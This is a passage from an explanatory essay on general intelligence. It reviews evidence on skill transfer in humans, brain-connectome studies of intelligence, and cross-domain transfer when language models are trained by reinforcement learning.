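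Correlations between abilities tend to be weaker among people with high scores than among those with low scores, which is one of the facts that process overlap theory is meant to explain. Inferring less general intelligence from weaker correlations would also lead to the strange conclusion that the most able people have the least of it.

According to Ilić and Gignac, Gignac and Szodorai proposed in 2024 that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold in AI models instead of a level of ability. By that definition, a weaker general factor would mean less general intelligence. But a group of models that are all bad at everything, to varying degrees, could then have a lot of general intelligence, and a model that could learn any job would have none if there were no other models to compare it with.

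Subasioglu and Subasioglu also infer integration within a model from correlations across models. Factor analysis can't support that inference either. The boxes of unconnected programs had a strong general factor but no integration. If one company spent its whole budget on chess and another on translation, the factor would weaken, although the programs would be no less connected.

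## How far human skills transfer between domains

If general intelligence comes from links between domains, people should be able to use what they learn in one domain in another. Psychologists call this near transfer when the two tasks are similar and far transfer when they have little in common. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala give the example of studying algebra, which would produce near transfer if it made someone better at geometry and far transfer if it made them better at Chinese.

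### The fortress and the tumour

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, both with some prompting.

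Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story with the same structure as the tumour puzzle. A general needs his whole army to capture a fortress, but the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off. He splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time. In one experiment, ten students read this story and were told to use it as a hint for the puzzle. All ten came up with the converging rays, while none of the ten students who hadn't read the story did.

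In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall. The experimenters then gave them all the tumour puzzle, but told only 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint. Eleven of those 12 solved it. Only three of the other 15 did, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so probably only one of the 15 noticed the analogy and used it.

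The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling 32 and 34 of its 43 details on average. The hint didn't tell anyone which story to use or how it applied. So nearly everyone could apply the analogy, but few noticed it without help. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* reports a replication in which the hint again made a significant difference.

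More people noticed the analogy when they had memorised only the fortress story. In that experiment, 16 of 37 people solved the puzzle without a hint, although two of them did so before reading the story, and 28 had solved it by the end. Noticing a useful analogy is harder in real life than in either experiment. Gick and Holyoak point out that someone with three stories in mind can try each of them, but almost anything in a person's memory might be useful for an everyday problem.

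Applying an analogy can also go wrong. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the people who read it, 80% suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of everyone else, although operating is impossible in the puzzle. Mathematical methods seem especially hard to transfer. Kilov describes an experiment in which students learned to solve a problem about garden plants using a least common multiple, then tried similar problems about marching bands and cookies. Only 50 to 68% succeeded, even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded.

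The hint's effect seems to support the vertical account, because the hint added no knowledge about rays or armies and only prompted people to search what they already knew, which a coordinator could do. But Gick and Holyoak suggest that people trying to memorise a story may store it in too much detail to see what it shares with a medical problem. If so, they lacked a good abstraction. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) propose that studying several examples can help people form a general rule that is easier to apply than any of the examples, which would be a horizontal solution to the same failure.

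### Experts outside familiar territory

Much of the research that Kilov reviews suggests that experts do not apply their knowledge flexibly, even though they have studied a great many examples. In a classic study by the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, chess experts were much better than weaker players at remembering positions from real games, but most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the experts' advantage seems to have come from remembering familiar patterns of pieces.

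Expert radiologists search medical images for small abnormalities, but in one study they were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.

Expertise can even hinder performance when a task changes. When researchers made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. In another experiment, chess experts solved four puzzles that all began with the same pattern. They then used the familiar solution on a fifth puzzle and missed a better one that less experienced players found.

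These findings are strong evidence that much of what experts know is narrow, even within their own field. But playing badly on the first evening under new bridge rules doesn't show how well someone would play after a month. The studies of rule changes also don't test whether an expert in one field would learn another field faster than a beginner.

### Did the skill transfer?

When someone is good at two things, it is hard to tell whether they transferred a skill from one to the other or were able from the start. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, favour the second explanation for people who excel in several fields, because those with greater cognitive ability acquire knowledge better and faster in any subject.

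Suppose a school has 100 quick pupils, who average 110 on a mathematics test, and 100 slower ones, who average 90. Sixty of the quick pupils and 20 of the slower ones join the chess club, where playing chess teaches them no mathematics. The club's average is still (60 × 110 + 20 × 90)/80 = 105, while everyone else averages about 97. The chess players are about eight points ahead in mathematics because quick pupils were more likely to join.

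Gick and Holyoak ran into this problem when they asked 45 students to solve the general's problem for themselves before trying the tumour puzzle. Twenty-two thought of dividing the army, and nine of them (41%) went on to suggest converging rays, compared with three of the other 23 (13%). The difference may reflect transfer, or the 22 may simply have been better at solving problems. Comparing all 45 students with a group who never saw the general's problem is more informative, because that comparison doesn't depend on who solved it. Twelve of the 45 (27%) suggested converging rays, compared with four of 50 (8%) in the other group.

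The best way to separate transfer from ability is to assign people to training at random and test them before and after. The trained and untrained groups then differ at the start only by chance. When researchers can't do this, they can look for a rule that gives some people more training for reasons unrelated to their ability. Adjusting for earlier test scores is a weaker method, because two people with the same score can still differ in ways that affect what they choose to study.

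### Training memory, music and chess

Hundreds of experiments have tested whether demanding mental exercises improve other abilities. Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of these experiments, leaving out studies in which participants had chosen the training. Their criteria excluded 18 of the 24 studies in an earlier review of chess, mostly because participants had chosen the training, there was no test beforehand, or the results came from questionnaires.

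The effect size is the trained group's gain minus the control group's gain, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before training. An effect of 0.13 would be about two points on an IQ scale. Some control groups did nothing special, so the trained group could have done better just because they expected to improve or tried harder. An active control group does a different engaging, mentally demanding activity, which makes differences in expectation or effort less likely.

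The table gives the effects on far transfer, such as from memory exercises to reasoning or from music lessons to cognitive and academic tests. The last column also corrects for publication bias, which is when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

| Training | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
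| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Music | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The evidence for near transfer was much stronger. Working-memory training improved typically developing children's scores on other memory tasks by 0.45, or 0.43 when compared with active control groups. The figures for adults were 0.20 and 0.15. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, another meta-analysis, by Sala and Gobet, of 41 studies, finds that the gains on memory tasks were larger when the task was more like the training. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth predicted this in 1901, when they proposed that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common.

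Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from cognitive training doesn't exist. The evidence rules out large benefits from the usual programmes, but not small ones. Trials typically had about 20 people in each group, whereas detecting an effect of 0.3 reliably takes about 175. The estimate for chess training compared with active control groups comes from only three samples. For adults who trained their working memory, the effect of 0.09 was statistically significant until the researchers corrected it for publication bias, and the corrected estimate is very imprecise.

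Sala and colleagues also used a rule that makes their results look more consistent than they are. When their main test found no effect, they generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero, so the estimates for many kinds of training end up near zero. This rule doesn't affect the uncorrected results, which also fall to a low level in studies with active control groups, averaging 0.03 across the working-memory studies.

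The dispute about music is still open. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet, reports a significant benefit from music training. It criticises them for leaving out near-transfer results in some groups of studies but not others. But a significant average that includes near transfer would not show that music lessons improve unrelated abilities.

### What a year of school does

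School lasts far longer than any of these training programmes and covers many more subjects. But more intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with different amounts of education would run into the selection problem. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering over 600,000 people, using only studies that tried to avoid this problem. The average gain was 3.4 IQ points per year of education, but it depended heavily on the method.

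Some studies compared people who had similar test scores as children but then spent different amounts of time in education. They found a gain of 1.2 points per additional year of education. The participants ranged from people who left school early to people who finished university, and many took the later test in old age. Selection could still explain part of the gain, because one childhood test is an imperfect measure of ability and people had their own reasons for staying in education.

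Changes in the law give better evidence. In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare young men from areas that had and hadn't yet made the change. If a reform keeps 40% of pupils in school for an extra year, the other 60% would have stayed anyway, and the average IQ score rises by 0.8 points, then the gain per extra year is 0.8/0.4 = 2 points. The Norwegian study estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year, while the average across all studies of this kind was 2.1. These estimates apply only to pupils who would otherwise have left school.

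Other studies used the cutoff dates for starting school. Two children born a few days apart can be almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. These studies found the largest gain, 5.2 points per year. However, the children were about ten years old on average and still in school, and many of the tests covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no such studies that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

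Multiplying these figures by 12 years of school could overstate the total gain, since later years may add less than earlier ones. But the evidence that schooling raises test scores is much stronger than the evidence that memory games do. The gains also go beyond vocabulary and general knowledge. Studies of changes in the law found a gain of 2.3 points per year on tests that need little outside knowledge, such as reasoning and memory. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, knowledge and reasoning.

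### General ability or many skills?

Higher scores on several tests could come from a rise in g or from separate improvements in the skills the tests measure. If schooling raised only g, every test should improve in proportion to its loading on g. A test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people from Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11 and who took ten tests at about 70. They compared three models, in which education affected the later scores only through general intelligence (g), through both g and some particular skills, or only through particular skills. The third model fitted best. Education was associated with better scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering stories.

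The three tests that didn't benefit were repeating digits backwards, putting letters and numbers in order, and remembering a sequence of positions. All three depend heavily on working memory. But Gorman (2023), in *Does schooling have lasting effects on cognitive function?*, found that working memory improved by a third to a half of a standard deviation when England and Wales raised the school leaving age to 16 in 1972, with little evidence of better verbal fluency or numeracy. Both studies found uneven benefits, but in different abilities.

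The Scottish result also depends on comparing models that all fitted the data well, and nobody assigned the participants to different amounts of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't settle the question with their larger collection of studies, because most of the studies had looked at individual tests instead of g.

A real improvement on many tests may not involve far transfer. A school that teaches reading, arithmetic, careful reasoning and how to concentrate could raise scores on a wide range of tests even if each lesson helped only on similar tests. To test for far transfer, researchers would have to add lessons in a single subject and see whether pupils improved in others.

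### How the four views can explain weak transfer

The specialist-collection view explains these findings most easily. If the mind is mostly a set of narrow skills, practising one should barely improve the others, and experts should struggle when familiar patterns disappear. But the view doesn't easily explain how 11 people solved the tumour puzzle after a vague hint. They had no practised skill for treating tumours, and they solved it by using a story about an army.

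The general-learner view also predicts weak transfer, as long as practice uses the learning ability without improving it. The evidence from schooling is harder to reconcile with this view if education makes people better at learning in general, because it is then unclear why other kinds of practice improve that ability so little. This difficulty doesn't arise if education only adds skills. Measuring how fast people learn something new after training would help to distinguish these possibilities better than another reasoning test.

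Training working memory doesn't noticeably improve reasoning, which is a problem for the vertical account because working memory is a leading candidate for part of the coordinator. A supporter can reasonably reply that the training didn't strengthen the coordinator, and that people may just have learned tricks for memory tasks, such as grouping digits. Sala and colleagues agree that better scores on those tasks needn't mean a better memory. But if the training didn't strengthen the coordinator, these experiments can't support the vertical account either.

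Limited transfer is hardest to explain on the horizontal account, which relies on people carrying knowledge between domains. One reply is that most of these programmes don't teach anything useful in other domains. Remembering sequences of digits doesn't teach people an idea they could use elsewhere, such as the inverse square law. The tumour experiments did give people a useful idea, and most of them could apply it once they knew to look for it.

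The links may also be real but too weak for these trials to detect. In the earlier mutualism example with four abilities, a change that raises one ability raises each of the others by only an eighth as much (0.130/1.039). Memory training improved children's memory scores by 0.43, so by that ratio an untrained ability should improve by about 0.05. The trials can't rule that out, since their 95% confidence interval for far transfer in children runs from −0.12 to 0.14. Links this weak could still matter over many years of development, though they would not let knowledge move freely between domains.

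Training doesn't seem to produce more far transfer in children than in adults. This weakens another defence of the horizontal account, that the important links form in childhood and a few months of training in adulthood would therefore reveal little about them. With active control groups, far transfer was 0.01 in typically developing children and 0.09 in adults, even though the children gained far more on memory tasks. Extra schooling also seems to help older pupils about as much as younger ones, at least between the ages of about 7 and 19. Neither finding reveals much about the earliest years, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob didn't include differences in education before the age of six, and a short course of memory games is very different from learning to talk.

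## What brain studies show about integration

If general intelligence depends on how well the brain organises its parts, people whose brains are organised differently should differ in intelligence. Neuroscientists have looked for this link in brain scans of tens of thousands of people. They often call what they find "coordination", but this doesn't always mean that one part of the brain directs the others.

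### Predicting a test score from a brain scan

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. No scanner can trace every nerve cell in a living person, so researchers divide the brain into a few hundred regions and estimate how strongly each pair is connected. For a structural connectome, they use the movement of water in the brain to work out where bundles of nerve fibres run. For a functional connectome, they record activity while the person lies still, and count two regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together. This can happen even when no nerve fibres link the two regions directly.

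A map with 360 regions has 360 × 359/2 = 64,620 possible connections, far more than the number of people in most studies. A model with that many numbers to choose from can easily find patterns that exist only by chance. Wilcox and Barbey (2023), in *Connectome-based predictive modeling of fluid intelligence*, dealt with this by always testing the model on someone it hadn't learned from. They scanned 159 young adults, who also had an hour to solve 29 difficult pattern puzzles, and then followed these steps:

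1. Leave one person out. Among the other 158, correlate each connection with the puzzle scores and discard those with a p-value above 0.01. If no connection had anything to do with the scores, about 646 would still pass.
2. Predict scores with a weighted sum, b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + …, where each c is the strength of a remaining connection and each b is its weight. A penalty for large weights helps to stop the model from fitting the quirks of these 158 people.
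3. Use the weights to predict the score of the person left out.
4. Repeat this for everyone, then compare the predictions with the actual scores.

The model accounted for 18% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between predicted and actual scores. Two ordinary mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, so a score on another such test would predict the puzzle score about as well as the scan did.

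### Four predictions about the whole brain

In his network neuroscience theory (2018), Aron Barbey proposed that g comes from the organisation of the whole brain rather than from one region or network. Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues tested four of the theory's predictions in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using data on 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. They combined each person's structural and functional data into a single map. They also checked their results in a separate sample of 145 people (Petrova, 2026, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*).

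The first prediction was that many networks contribute to g, and models that used connections across the whole brain did predict g better than models limited to one network. The Debrief's *New Study Reveals Intelligence Doesn't Come From One Part of the Brain* reports that g captured nearly 59% of the variance in the participants' test scores. That figure measures how much the tests had in common, not how well the scans predicted g. The 18% from 2023 is a better guide to what such models can do, though it comes from different people, a different test and functional scans alone.

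The second prediction concerned weak links between distant regions. A weak link might have relatively few fibres but join two groups of regions that otherwise have few connections between them. Among the connections that predicted higher scores, the weak ones tended to be longer than the strong ones. Long connections take a lot of resources to maintain, so it makes sense for the brain to have only a few thick ones. Brain activity can also adjust a weak link more easily, which might help people switch between tasks.

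The third prediction was that more intelligent people have more of a "small-world" network, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters but any region can reach any other in a few steps. In a circle of 100 regions, each connected to the nearest two on either side, half of the possible links among a region's four neighbours exist, so clustering is high. But a signal needs 25 steps to reach the opposite side. Adding one link straight across cuts this to a single step and leaves the clustering almost unchanged. Researchers often measure how easily regions can reach one another by global efficiency, the average of 1/d over all pairs of regions, where d is the number of steps between them. The added link raises the opposite pair's value of 1/d from 0.04 to 1. In the 2026 study, people with higher g had more clustering and shorter paths.

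The last prediction was about regions that can push the brain into patterns of activity it wouldn't easily enter on its own. The usual measure of this ability, modal control, comes from a simple model of how activity spreads through the brain's connections. For region i it is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (1 − λ<sub>j</sub>²)v<sub>ij</sub>²,

where λ<sub>j</sub> is the fraction of pattern j that survives each time step and v<sub>ij</sub> is how much region i takes part in it. A pattern that keeps 90% of its strength has a weight of 0.19, and one that keeps only 20% has a weight of 0.96. Regions therefore score highly if they take part in patterns that fade fast. People with higher g had higher modal control in some regions, including ones involved in executive functions and vision.

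### Links or steering?

The long-range links don't clearly support the horizontal account, and the steering regions don't clearly support the vertical one. A connection between two brain regions isn't necessarily a link between two domains, because reading a map and telling a story each use many regions. A long-range link might let knowledge of space help with language, but it might also carry a control signal from a frontal region to the visual system. A global workspace would need long-range links too.

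The modal control of the steering regions is calculated from their connections. It estimates what a region could do, and none of these studies observed one region directing another. The regions with the highest modal control are not necessarily hubs, which are regions with unusually many or strong connections. Gu and colleagues applied the measure to the brain in *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015) and found that weakly connected regions were best placed to reach difficult states.

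Yeung et al. (2025), in *Relative strength variability measures for brain structural connectomes*, found that people with higher g had brain networks that were more resilient to a simulated targeted attack, which removes the most important regions first. One would expect the opposite if intelligence depended on a few irreplaceable hubs.

In an interview with Our Narratives, lead researcher Ramsey Wilcox separates coordination from executive control. He compares coordination to the water pipes in a house, which determine where water can go, and executive control to the taps, which determine where it actually goes. His theory is mostly about coordination in this sense, which would help a mind that works by direct links just as much. The theory therefore gives less support to the vertical account than the word "coordination" suggests. Elsewhere in the interview, Wilcox describes something closer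 to a coordinator. He says frontal and parietal hubs communicate more with one network when someone is remembering the past and with another when they need to concentrate on what is in front of them.

### A larger study with a different answer

A study reported in the journal *Cerebral Cortex* in January 2026 found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and whole-brain efficiency or small-worldness. Molloy, Taxali and colleagues analysed functional scans of 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, then repeated the analysis on 847 adults. They had presented the work at a conference in 2025, in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*.

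Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, explains that measures of individual regions did much better. Fifteen of 16 such measures predicted the children's general ability. The best predictor was how strongly a region connects to others in its own network. Children with higher ability tended to have stronger connections of this kind in the cerebellum but weaker ones in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Averaging over the whole brain would hide a pattern like this.

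The 847 adults and Wilcox's 831 all came from the Human Connectome Project, so the children's age can't explain the disagreement. The more important difference is that Molloy and colleagues mapped the brain using functional connections alone, whereas Wilcox and colleagues combined functional and structural data. A person's brain can be more small-world than average on one map and less so on the other.

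Other studies of functional connections are consistent with Molloy's result. One of the first studies to link IQ to an efficient network had only 19 participants, but Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) analysed four separate samples, with over 2,000 people in total, in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*. They found no significant association between g and global efficiency or small-worldness in any sample, including one of about 1,000 adults from the Human Connectome Project. Greater clustering was associated with higher g in two samples.

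Structural maps give a different result. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), which covers 38,824 people, reports modest positive associations between g and whole-network measures, including global efficiency. When the researchers measured connections by the number of fibre paths their software traced, the median association was 0.18. Much of this could reflect brain size, because the number of paths correlated at 0.80 with brain volume, which correlates at about 0.3 with g. If brain volume were the only link between the paths and g, their expected correlation would be about 0.24 (0.80 × 0.3). When the researchers instead measured how well organised the fibres were, which is only weakly related to brain size, the median association was still 0.13.

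So the two 2026 results don't directly contradict each other, but Wilcox and colleagues' small-world finding seems to depend on what counts as a connection, which makes it weak support for a general theory of intelligence. Other parts of their work are better supported. Like Wilcox and colleagues, Molloy's team predicted general ability most accurately with a model that used every connection in the brain, over 87,000 of them. Measures of individual regions had only 36 to 39% of that model's predictive power. Both studies therefore suggest that the relevant differences are spread widely across the brain. Which regions matter is less certain, since Metzen and colleagues tried two other regional measures and found no region that predicted g consistently across their samples.

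Widespread differences don't necessarily mean that the brain integrates its parts well. If each test uses many small, unrelated processes, as in Thomson's model, we would also expect predictive connections all over the brain.

Some of the differences may reflect children's social and economic circumstances rather than intelligence. In *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, Marek, Donohue and colleagues compared brain scans with 649 facts about children in the study that Molloy's team had used. Of the 40 facts most strongly associated with functional connections, 37 concerned these circumstances. Adjusting for them reduced the associations between brain and IQ by 40%, and the researchers could no longer detect those associations among children from better-off backgrounds. The adjustment may remove too much, because parents' abilities can affect both the family's income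 and the child's scores. Even so, a model trained on these scans could be partly detecting poverty, or the stress and lost sleep that come with it.

### What everyone's brain has in common

Even a perfect prediction of g from brain scans would explain only why some people score higher than others. Everyone in these studies has long-range links, hubs and small-world networks, so comparing them with one another can't show whether general intelligence depends on having these features.

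Comparing species is a better way to judge whether a feature is enough for general intelligence. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons and a small-world nervous system, but its abilities are very limited. This suggests that a small-world network is not enough, though it might still be necessary. To find out whether humans need some part of the brain's organisation, researchers have to see what happens when that part stops working.

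### When the coordinator is damaged

The neuroscientist John Duncan and others found that the same frontal and parietal regions become more active during many different tasks, such as doing harder sums, remembering more locations or ignoring a misleading word. Duncan called these the "multiple-demand" regions. He proposed that they divide a complex problem into simpler parts and bring together what each step needs, which is very close to the coordinator's role in the vertical account.

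Studies of brain damage give stronger evidence that a task depends on these regions than scans, which can show only that the regions are active during the task. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) describes three people with frontal-lobe damage who still had high scores on a standard IQ test that relies heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge. They scored at least 20 points lower on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. One would expect this pattern if the damage had removed a coordinator, leaving old knowledge intact but making new problems much harder.

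Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues then asked whether the location of the damage mattered or only the amount. Their 2010 study, *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, compared people with damage in many places. Those who had lost more tissue in the multiple-demand regions had fallen further below their estimated pre-injury ability to solve new problems. Damage outside those regions didn't predict the loss.

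A 2018 follow-up, *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system*, looked at 80 patients and distinguished the multiple-demand regions from nearby regions that respond only to language. Damage to the language regions predicted difficulty producing words but not difficulty solving new problems. This is also evidence against a strong version of Spelke's proposal, because if people depended on language to combine knowledge, losing language should make many new problems harder for them. The study doesn't show whether the patients needed language to develop that ability as children.

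These studies are the best evidence from the brain for the vertical account, because they link the loss of particular tissue to a particular kind of failure. But they aren't experiments. A stroke often destroys the fibres beneath a region as well as the region itself, so some patients' failures may come from losing long-range links rather than a coordinator. The damaged regions may also do some ordinary job that every new problem requires, such as holding several items in mind. Damage to them would then impair problem solving even if they don't direct it.

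Epilepsy surgery provides a similar natural test of the horizontal account. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, many patients can't name an object shown only to their right hemisphere, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Yet their scores on intelligence tests usually change little, so the brain can evidently lose many long-range links and keep most of its general ability. But each hemisphere still has its own frontal and parietal regions and its own internal links, including the long ones between lobes that Buchanan and colleagues found especially closely associated with g. The operation is therefore better evidence that the two hemispheres can work separately than that links between capacities are unimportant.

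## Whether training AI in one domain improves it in others

Researchers can copy an AI model, train the copy on mathematics alone and compare it with the original in other domains. This tests the horizontal account more directly than studies of chess clubs or school reforms, because people can't be copied. Correlations between benchmark scores are weaker evidence, since they can appear even when the abilities are unconnected.

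Transfer is positive when training in one domain improves performance in another, and negative when it makes performance worse. A simple measure compares outside training with direct training:

T = (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>)/(s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>).

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the model's score in domain B before the extra training, s<sub>A</sub> is its score in B after training in domain A, and s<sub>B</sub> is its score in B after training in B. T is 1 if training in A raises the score in B as much as training in B does, 0 if it doesn't change the score, and negative if it lowers it.

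In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, "7B" means about 7 billion adjustable numbers, and "Base" means the model has had only pretraining. The model's average puzzle score was 9.1% at first, 22.4% after training on mathematics and 62.0% after training on puzzles, so T was 13.3/52.9, or about 0.25. Its code score fell from 67.5% to 64.2% after training on mathematics and rose to 74.0% after training on code, so T was about −0.5. This value is so negative mainly because training on code added only 6.5 percentage points.

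A model can have many skills without any transfer between them. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, but it had learned each skill from examples. When DeepMind tried it on tasks left out of its training, the earlier training helped with some but not with an Atari boxing game.

### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

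Mathematics is the usual starting point because a computer can easily check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models strong in mathematics and found that most hadn't carried their gains to other domains. The training method seemed to matter most. To check this, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. On a test of programming-contest problems, the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9% with imitation.

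Their summary measure, the Transferability Index, divides the average percentage improvement on other tests by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of about 80, where 100 would mean equal improvement. But most of this came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 7% to 37% on the other three tests. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. Another team later gave the same planning test to the same model without the reinforcement learning, and it scored 54.3%. The model could probably solve many of these problems before this training but didn't answer in the form that the first team's test required.

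*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (mostly predicting what a program will do without running it). Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but to improve at logic, tables or simulation they needed training in that domain.

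The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on a competition exam, compared with 15.8% after training on problems of mixed difficulty. But it scored only 73.1% on short programming tasks, compared with 82.3% after the mixed training. The training that most improves a model's mathematics may therefore not be the best for its general ability.

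Three more studies add other combinations. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on mathematics or on ordinary chat requests. For the chat requests, a second model scored the replies without any correct answers to compare them with. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of their results, with gains in percentage points. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

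| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Score before | Gain | Gain from direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Logic | MATH500 | 36.4% | +24.2 | +25.7 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Logic | 21.3% | +9.0 | +76.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Chat | MATH500 | 71.6% | +7.6 | +8.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Short programs | 58.5% | +24.4 | Not tested |
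| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Using software tools | 30.9% | −8.2 | Not tested |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Mathematics | Using software tools | 43.3% | +9.3 | Not tested |

Transfer between two domains can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Logic training improved mathematics nearly as much as direct training did (T is about 0.9), but mathematics training did little for logic (T is about 0.1). The logic test used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

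Part of the explanation is probably that the mathematics gain was inflated. The same untrained model scored about 40% on MATH500 in one study and 71.6% in the other. After logic training in the first study, it reached 60.6%, still below the score Yin's team recorded before any training. Much of the 24-point gain may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly. Yin's team checked for this in their own results. Training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer was rare throughout. The better-supported gain is therefore smaller, at seven or eight points.

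The puzzle scores in Li's study have the same problem. On one of the two puzzle tests, the base model scored 0.27%, and training on code, which contains no such puzzles, raised its score to 31%. A version that had already learned to follow instructions started at 31.5%, and mathematics training didn't improve its score. Changing only the standard wording around each question could also cut a trained model's score from 31% to under 1%. So the T of 0.25 for mathematics and puzzles overstates how much reasoning carried over.

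The last two rows of the table are harder to explain away, because training on the same problems made one model worse at using software tools and the other better. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training a Qwen model specialised in mathematics on just eight graph problems raised its MATH500 score by 21%, but Meta's Llama models improved little outside the domain they trained on. Most of these experiments use Qwen models, which are also far smaller than the best current systems, so a value of T from one of them may be a poor guide to T for another model.

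Agents, which act in a series of steps instead of answering one question, show similarly mixed results. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training in one environment usually improved performance in others and occasionally worsened it, but the agents remained much worse in new environments than in the one they had trained in. Some of the benefit resembled near transfer. For example, shopping online and answering questions from the web both involve searching.

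### Why mathematics gains so easily

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, as do Yang, Wang and colleagues. The web contains a vast amount of mathematics and code but relatively few knights-and-knaves puzzles. A model may therefore know how to solve an equation but often fail to do it, perhaps because it guesses too early. Any training that rewards careful work could then raise its mathematics score, but would help less on a puzzle if the model has never learned the method.

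This is plausible, but the researchers inferred what was in the pretraining data from how the models behaved and from general descriptions of their training. Domains that are rare in pretraining can also improve through training in a suitable other domain. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Transferability for General Reasoning* that training on tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0. In their experiments, mathematics was one of the least useful domains for improving others, although it is the one developers use most.

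Some of the mathematics gains may come from memorisation. Earlier experiments had raised Qwen models' scores by rewarding them at random or for wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces most of this improvement to MATH500 problems that the models had already seen in pretraining. The same researchers also generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that only correct rewards produced lasting gains on those problems.

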